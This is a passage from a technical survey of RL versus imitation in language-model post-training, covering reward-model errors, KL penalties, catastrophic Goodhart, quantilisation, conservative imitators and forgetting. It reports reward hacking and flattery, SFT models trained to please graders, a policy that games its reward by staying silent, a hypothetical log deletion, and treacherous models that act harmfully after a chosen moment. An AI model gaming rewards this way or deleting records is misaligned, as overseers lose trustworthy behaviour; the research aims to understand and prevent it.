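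*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied a related equation to language models. The equation predicts that a behaviour's log-odds will change in proportion to how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. After the researchers fitted one constant to a single run, the equation predicted the gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements from before reinforcement learning were also enough to predict whether a given reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. The SFT model's rate of misbehaviour was informative, but it could change greatly during reinforcement learning.

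Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures behind such changes. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model. Suppose a model trains in 20 environments, each with its own loophole. A habit that exploits one loophole earns reward in a twentieth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. Adding environments is a common remedy for narrow tricks, but it becomes less attractive if this prediction is right.

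### Does imitation escape?

Imitation learning does not search for the judge's weak points. A clone that samples its answers repeats a mistake the demonstrators share about as often as they make it, as with other flaws in demonstrations. Sampling at a low temperature makes the mistake more frequent if it is the most common choice.

Imitation doesn't guarantee that a model's mistakes will be easy to spot. Evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to questions given by the models that Wen and colleagues started from. Demonstrations can also teach reward-seeking directly. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make versions of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the party it had learned to please.

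Imitation also amplifies judges' shared mistakes when the training examples are selected by rating. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt and trains on the one chosen by judges who prefer flattery 60% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good, one round raises the share of flattering answers from 5% to 6%, and ten rounds, with new answers each time, raise it to about 25%. Each round is ordinary supervised learning, but the selection makes the process behave like slow reinforcement learning.

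A single round of best-of-16, however, can make a behaviour at most 16 times as common, because at least one of the 16 samples has to show it. A behaviour that the SFT model shows once in 100,000 answers will appear in at most 16 of 100,000 selected answers. Reinforcement learning builds on its own changes over thousands of updates, so it has no comparable limit unless developers impose one, usually with a KL penalty.

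Most large SFT datasets involve some selection. OpenAI says its GPT-4o training included SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and the models' responses may already reflect the preferences of earlier judges.

### Repairing the reward

Aouad and colleagues cite a theorem about *unhackable* rewards, which no change of policy can raise while lowering the true reward. Except in trivial cases, an unhackable reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The realistic goal is therefore to make exploitation rarer or to delay it.

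Collecting new feedback during training is the oldest of these repairs. In the 2017 system, people kept comparing new clips as training went on, and the system selected the pairs for which its predictions were most uncertain. If the policy finds a kind of answer that only the reward model overrates, the next comparisons should expose the error. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their quality. But people judging new clips from the same camera angle would still have rewarded the robot hand. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings were also recent judgements by users, yet they probably contributed to the flattery.

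*Ensembles* use disagreement between reward models as a sign that a score may be unreliable. Suppose three models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points, give a familiar answer scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and a strange one scores of −1, 3 and 5. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0, but if the policy's reward is the lowest of the three scores, the familiar answer earns more, 1.9 against −1. An *uncertainty penalty* similarly subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a proof that pessimistic scoring can succeed where the best-fitting reward model fails, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

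Neither method detects a mistake that is consistent in the data. If judges regularly prefer flattery, all three reward models will learn to score it highly, and their scores will agree. The policy then receives a high reward for flattery, with no penalty.

Correcting a mistake that human judges share requires better-informed judges. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the video so that people could judge depth, which solved that problem. For language models, Wen and colleagues list ways for other models to help the judge: splitting the task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques and debating the answer. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. In their own experiments, an automatic check based on a model's internal activity was not much better than chance at detecting the RLHF model's faulty programs, although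 it had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly.

Developers can also give judges more time. The money that pays for 10,000 three-minute judgements would pay for 1,000 half-hour ones. The larger set is better for averaging out random mistakes, but if most judges miss the same error in three minutes, the smaller set may produce the better reward model.

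## Keeping reinforcement learning close to an imitator

The KL penalty in RLHF is a compromise between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the reference policy is usually an SFT model that learned to imitate people. Developers hope that people's judgements will improve the policy without leading it to do things people would never do.

For a single prompt, let $F(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy is the tilted target from earlier, here with the factor $Z$ that makes its probabilities add up to one:

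$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To prove this, solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{ref}$ and leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Physicists call $\pi^*$ the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that control theorists found the same form in the 2000s and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

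An answer that the reference policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by $B$, no answer can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

### A rare flaw with a high score

Suppose an SFT model shows a flawed behaviour in one answer out of 1,000, and the reward model scores that behaviour 9 points above everything else. At $\beta=1$, the flawed answers have a weight of $0.001\times e^9 = 8.1$ and the other answers together have 0.999, so flawed answers get 89% of the probability. At $\beta=3$, the multiplier is only $e^3 = 20$, and they get 2%. The share changes abruptly between these two values, rising from 29% at $\beta=1.5$ to 64% at $\beta=1.2$.

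A high $\beta$ suppresses real improvements too. If a better kind of answer makes up 10% of the SFT model's output and scores 2 points above the rest, its share rises to 45% at $\beta=1$ but only to 18% at $\beta=3$. Developers would need to know the size of the largest false reward to choose well between these values.

Checking the reward model on the SFT model's own answers may not reveal the flaw, because a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a similar case, in which an automatic judge overrates many different bad outputs and each expert label corrects the score of only one. If 1,000 equally likely bad outputs together make up 0.1% of the model's answers, even 1.8 million labels on those answers will almost certainly leave some errors for strong optimisation to exploit.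 About 20,000 labels are enough if the answers to be labelled are drawn from a better distribution.

*Envelope sampling* starts from all the rewards within a set distance of the current judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that a policy optimised for any of those rewards would assign to that output, then samples outputs in proportion to these maxima. In experiments on clinical notes and on a task designed to produce flattery, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, but using the original model's samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within the set distance of the judge, which developers usually can't verify.

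A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move while optimizing the reward but, unlike envelope sampling, does not try to repair the reward itself. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge. It also notes that some large training runs have succeeded without one.

### When a tiny divergence buys a huge reward

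The worked example had one false reward of a known size, but even a strong penalty can fail if false rewards have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Their result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

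For example, suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. A new policy could give an answer with an error above $t$ with probability $10/t$, and otherwise act as before. Its average reward then rises by at least about 10, whatever the value of $t$. The table gives the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, both for this case and for a light tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$.

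| Error threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same false gain with almost no divergence from the reference by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality has light tails, such a small divergence can hardly raise it above the reference policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the formula for the optimum, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so there is no best policy.

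The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which could allow true gains. They also looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found little sign of them. One 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 sampled answers roughly followed a normal distribution. They then searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a divergence of 13 nats. But they could not search every string, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, such as financial returns.

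Light tails are enough only if the errors are unrelated to quality. If they are, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample for errors that do depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores answers perfectly except within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Nearly all the highest scores then go to answers in this middle range with large positive errors. As one selects for higher scores, average quality therefore levels off. The paper puts its limit at zero, but it is one standard deviation above the average, because better answers in the middle range need smaller errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues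 had measured to errors that depend on the answer.

Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can also remove information. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They use the Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily. With the order-2 version, the penalties for the heavy-tailed changes in the table would be 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the penalty would rise rather than fall as errors became rarer. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the false reward finite. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy reward closer to a gold reward than a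 KL penalty did.

### When the imitator is unsure what people would do

The penalty can also fail because of the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers want the policy to stay close to trusted people but can only penalise its distance from a model that imitates them. Training the imitator makes $KL(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $KL(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but neither limits $KL(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{people})$. Suppose an engineer would never delete a certain log, but an imitator without enough evidence to rule this out gives deletion a probability of 1%. A policy that always deletes the log has a divergence of only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the engineer.

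Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator and has these premises:

1. The imitator is a Bayesian predictor. It considers every program that could describe the people it learned from, and gives shorter programs more weight in advance.
2. The reward is imperfect, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum is dangerous.
3. The policy is capable enough to find such strategies, and something eventually happens that has never happened before.

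After an unprecedented event, some policy can get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit, however long it acts. In bits, this limit is roughly the combined length of the shortest programs that specify the reward, the event and how close to the maximum to get, so it is lower when the event is simple to describe.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a variant that acts identically until the event and maximises the reward from then on. If the variant is 20 bits longer, its initial weight is about a millionth of the original's. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of data from that period can change this ratio. When the event comes, the imitator therefore still gives about a millionth of its probability to maximising the reward. A policy that switches to maximising the reward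 at that point adds at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator. This increase happens only once, so over 1,000 tokens it averages at most 0.014 nats per token.

As training data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

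KL divergence is nonetheless safer than some alternatives. One alternative is to limit the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. Under that limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward would become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copied the trusted people.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and the policy in training wrote the teacher's. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as the teacher's reference policy. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune. It was either too weak to restrain a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the policy to learn anything. The researchers therefore gave the policy a KL budget of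 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

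GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral the better teacher 89% of the time against the 20-nat policy and 85% of the time against the 10-nat policy. In conversations twice as long, the same budget allowed half as much divergence per token. Even so, the policy with a 10-nat budget gave empty replies about as often as in the shorter conversations, and the policy with a 20-nat budget gave them more often.

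A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens in one conversation out of 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training had such a silent teacher. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often this simple behaviour occurs. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count the conversations. The experiment also does not test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising policies are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The results come from six training runs with a single reward.

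Readers who discussed the paper online disagreed about how much an unfamiliar situation limits an imitator. One view was that if people can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend past behaviour too. The reply was that rewards often extend further, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

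Even if behaviour extends as far as reward, the theorem still applies, because an imitator can correctly guess what people would do and still assign a little probability to something they wouldn't. If reward extends further, a penalty strict enough to block every step that people wouldn't take would also block an unfamiliar route to the cure.

### Sampling from the imitator's best actions

*Quantilisation* replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results. A quantiliser ranks the actions of a base policy by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, with each action weighted by its base probability. To approximate this, one could sample 100 answers from a language model and pick one at random from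 the ten that score highest.

A quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so its expected harm of any kind is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. If the flawed behaviour has a base probability of 0.001 and scores highest, it makes up 1% of what a top-10% quantiliser does and 10% of what a top-1% quantiliser does. The size of its false reward doesn't change these shares, because a quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same bound on expected harm achieves a higher expected reward.

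Limiting the harm does not ensure a benefit. Kwa and colleagues also studied a quantiliser, a policy that picks at random among answers with rewards above a threshold. If errors in the reward are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the base policy, because nearly all the selected answers owe their high rewards to error.

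The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. A system that chooses a top-10% action ten times can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the base policy. Ranking whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the base policy must then produce good plans often enough to sample them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. If the heap comes from an imitator, the imitator's uncertainty still matters, though less than with a KL penalty. A top-10% quantiliser could delete the engineer's log at most 10% of the time, while a policy allowed a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator could delete it every time.

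Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilisers for a different reason. It predicts that they would restrict all planning and execution, which would reduce performance too much for them to be worthwhile.

### An imitator that asks for help

Instead of leaving a little probability on everything that people might do, an imitator can hand the doubtful cases to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that works as follows:

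1. It keeps a collection of models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. At each step, it selects the models with the most weight. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the cut-off, and a lower $\alpha$ lets in more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

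If three models give action A probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20%, and action B probabilities of 30%, 40% and 80%, the imitator chooses A 20% of the time, chooses B 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 50% of the time. If the models all give the same probabilities, it never asks.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those selected, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The chance that the true model is always selected is at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's initial weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in 100 million, that chance is at least 99%. The imitator may never stop asking, but its requests become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities has a finite bound. These guarantees hold in a world that never resets, whereas earlier theory let the learner start again after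 each attempt.

However, the bounds are very loose. With those values and two possible actions, the bound on the sum of cubes is about $5\times10^{31}$. Another theorem limits the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were in charge, but with the same values it gives no limit unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below $10^{-10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

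In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the bounds suggest. It made restaurant recommendations for a travel agent with three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the agent. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was roughly 4% of the steps in which a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The theory assumes that the collection contains an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Setting $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$. The demonstrator must be available whenever the imitator queries them, which may be impractical if, for example, a car is about to crash.

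Computation is a further obstacle, because the imitator has to compare many complete models at every step. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post about this imitator, Paul Christiano objected that efficient learning algorithms probably run a single model most of the time. He also worried about models that predict people well until a chosen moment and then act harmfully. If the true model takes 100 bits more to describe than such a model, it starts with $2^{100}$ times less weight, and the number of requests could grow in proportion. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to predict the person and also decide when to stop. Christiano replied that a component of a program isn't always simpler than the whole program.

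This imitator could also be the reference policy for reinforcement learning. Because its probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator. Developers can measure the divergence from the imitator, and limiting it would also limit the divergence from the demonstrator, which is the one that matters. In the example of the log, the imitator would give deletion a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence would allow it. The policy would sometimes have to stop and ask, because the imitator's probabilities don't add up to one.

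Nobody has tested this combination, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it. But they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

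## Performance in new situations and loss of old abilities

A company that fine-tunes a language model to summarise business reports may want to know whether the model can also summarise court judgments, which were not in the training data, and whether it still translates French as well as before. The first question is about generalisation and the second is about forgetting, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that fine-tuning hardly changes will forget little, but it may also learn nothing that carries over to new tasks.

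Researchers have reported that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and causes less forgetting. The evidence on forgetting is stronger. In tests of generalisation, SFT often matches reinforcement learning when trained on better data, but much of that data has come from models trained by reinforcement learning.

### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to train an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. The first was a card game in which the model got four cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number once to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated these values. In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to name its moves by compass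 direction, such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions, such as "slightly left".

Each task had a text version and an image version. With images, the researchers could also change how things looked. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on ones in cities around the world.

| Task and change | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
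|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new direction names | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new direction names | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

With new direction names, the score is the percentage of individual moves that were correct. The percentages for new cities would fit a test of only 18 routes, with 3 successes initially, 2 after SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning. If so, the model completed only one fewer route after SFT, but the gain from reinforcement learning is too large to be due to chance.

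Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same amount of computing, but they learned from different information. SFT used fixed correct answers, while in reinforcement learning a program checked the model's own answers and reported mistakes so that the model could try again. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rules by 5.99 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.48 points with a single check.

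### Instructions that never changed

The SFT model scored 1.3% on single moves, which is probably worse than guessing. This suggests that the model could still navigate but kept answering with compass directions.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this idea with two text models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that SFT had taught the models to ignore the rules in the prompt, because the rules were identical in every training example. To check, they built fake tests in which the prompt gave new rules but the scoring used the old ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% on the fake card game, close to its 71% under the training rules. When the scoring used the new rules, the model scored zero. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern in Sokoban but not in the card game.

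Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the SFT data, varying the rules between prompts and adding written reasoning before each answer. The table gives Llama's success rates in the card game.

| Training | Face cards count 10, as in training | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
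| SFT, written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules largely solved the problem when face cards counted as 5. It achieved only 6% on the values that Chu and colleagues had tested, because the model also had to calculate with numbers it had not seen in training. Adding written reasoning substantially improved that result. Unchanging prompts therefore explain only part of the original failure.

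Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from another model, which they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct solutions. SFT therefore trained models to copy methods that reinforcement learning had already refined. The comparison also did not equalise data or computing, and the reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak. In Sokoban, for example, it reached only 43% with Llama on the version used for training.

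### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that the length of training can determine whether a model trained on mathematics appears to improve in other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, but its scores in other subjects had risen little or fallen. Over eight passes, many of those scores dipped and then rose above their starting level. The programming score went from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%.

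Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With 640 updates of the same size in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8%.

The results also depended on the training data and the base model. Training on lower-quality mathematics solutions cut the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple number game, similar to the card game, raised it to 43.8%. Smaller base models gained little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning rather than its method. After training on mathematics alone, models also complied with more harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes.

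Ren and colleagues varied one factor in each experiment and held the others fixed. They compared SFT runs only with other SFT runs, so the results show that SFT can generalise well, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 kinds of reasoning task outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. In the usual comparison, SFT uses one correct solution to each problem, while reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at the same problem. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger SFT datasets to match reinforcement learning in different ways.

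| What the SFT data matched | Examples | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, one correct solution each | About 15,000 | Well below reinforcement learning |
| Problems solved at least once during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better, with less data |
| Number of correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
| Number of all attempts, right and wrong | About 138,000 | Level with reinforcement learning |

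The last dataset also equalised the amount of computation used for the updates. About 98,000 of its solutions ended in a wrong answer, yet adding them helped, perhaps because many of their steps were right. The larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and the trained models used these methods more often outside mathematics.

The source of the solutions also mattered, with those from the model trained with reinforcement learning working better than those from a larger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from the larger one, and SFT on this mixture did better than reinforcement learning. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, this approach required running reinforcement learning first. SFT could usefully pass on what reinforcement learning had found, but this is not evidence that developers could have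 skipped reinforcement learning.

Some of the gap may come from answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7%. The model trained with SFT on one of the larger model's solutions per problem scored 1.1%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of that model's output.

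*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that reinforcement learning filters its own data. Common algorithms such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same problem and learn nothing when all the attempts earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, or fails it 99% of the time, eight attempts will all have the same outcome in 92% of cases. Reinforcement learning therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty, while SFT learns from all its data. Experiments with SFT data of different difficulty supported this explanation, which would also account for Hou and colleagues' finding that dropping the unsolved problems helped.

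### Tests with human preferences

Automatic checks supplied the rewards in all of these comparisons. The results may not carry over to RLHF, where the reward model also has to score unfamiliar answers accurately.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is the main early test of RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, then tested the results on news articles. They also tested models that others had trained to follow instructions, using two sets of unfamiliar instructions. In the harder set, each instruction involved several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 judged the outputs in place of humans.

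RLHF outperformed SFT on every test, with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it is less clear whether it generalised better. Performance fell by about the same amount for both methods when they moved from Reddit posts to news, and when they were tested on the easier instructions. RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions. Both methods used the same base model, but RLHF used comparisons as well as demonstrations.

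The reward model's ability to judge summaries carried over from Reddit posts to news better than the models' ability to write them. Its agreement with human judges fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news, and people also agree with one another less about news summaries. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries gave better results than RLHF on both kinds of text.

Lambert writes that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning. Kirk and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that RLHF produces better answers in every setting tested and loses less performance when conditions differ greatly from training. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a simple linear reward model, the generalisation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples. This does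 not settle which claim is right, because the proof requires the training data to cover the relevant features, and an unfamiliar task may well break that condition.

### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT ones. RLHF also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. Surprisingly, a stronger KL penalty lowered quality and reduced variety further.

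More recent evidence suggests that SFT can remove even more variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. The "Think" models first had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. The "Instruct" models started from the end of that stage and had further SFT on data from a wider range of sources. Both then had DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

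| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The difference from Kirk and colleagues' results probably comes from the demonstrations. Their SFT model for summaries learned from many Reddit users, while the Think models learned from two teachers. A model that imitates many writers well produces more varied text than one that imitates only two well.

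Part of this loss is the disappearance of wrong answers, which is not bad. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The models trained only by reinforcement learning had also changed less in general. Their stories beat the base model's about half the time, while the other two groups' stories did so more than 97% of the time.

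Variety and quality can improve together. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a bonus for novelty made three models' answers more varied on an unfamiliar test. GPT-4 also rated those answers higher than answers from models trained with ordinary RLHF.

### What fine-tuning erases

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after SFT and after reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

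The amount a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so researchers trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and keeping old abilities. Old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a substantial loss of old abilities.

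One quantity predicted the loss whichever method they used. It is the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{new task}}\big[KL(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Developers can therefore estimate forgetting during training without testing the old abilities, which for a language model are too many to list.

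To study this link, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different policies could be perfect. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), while the size of the change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed some of the remaining variation to noisy measurements.

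### Why reinforcement learning stays close

There is a simple reason to expect reinforcement learning to find a nearby solution. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for one prompt, $P(C)$ the total probability it gives to correct answers, and $p_C$ its distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = KL(q\,\|\,p_C) + \log\frac{1}{P(C)}$$

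The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the closest perfect policy is $p_C$, which keeps only the model's correct answers, in their original proportions.

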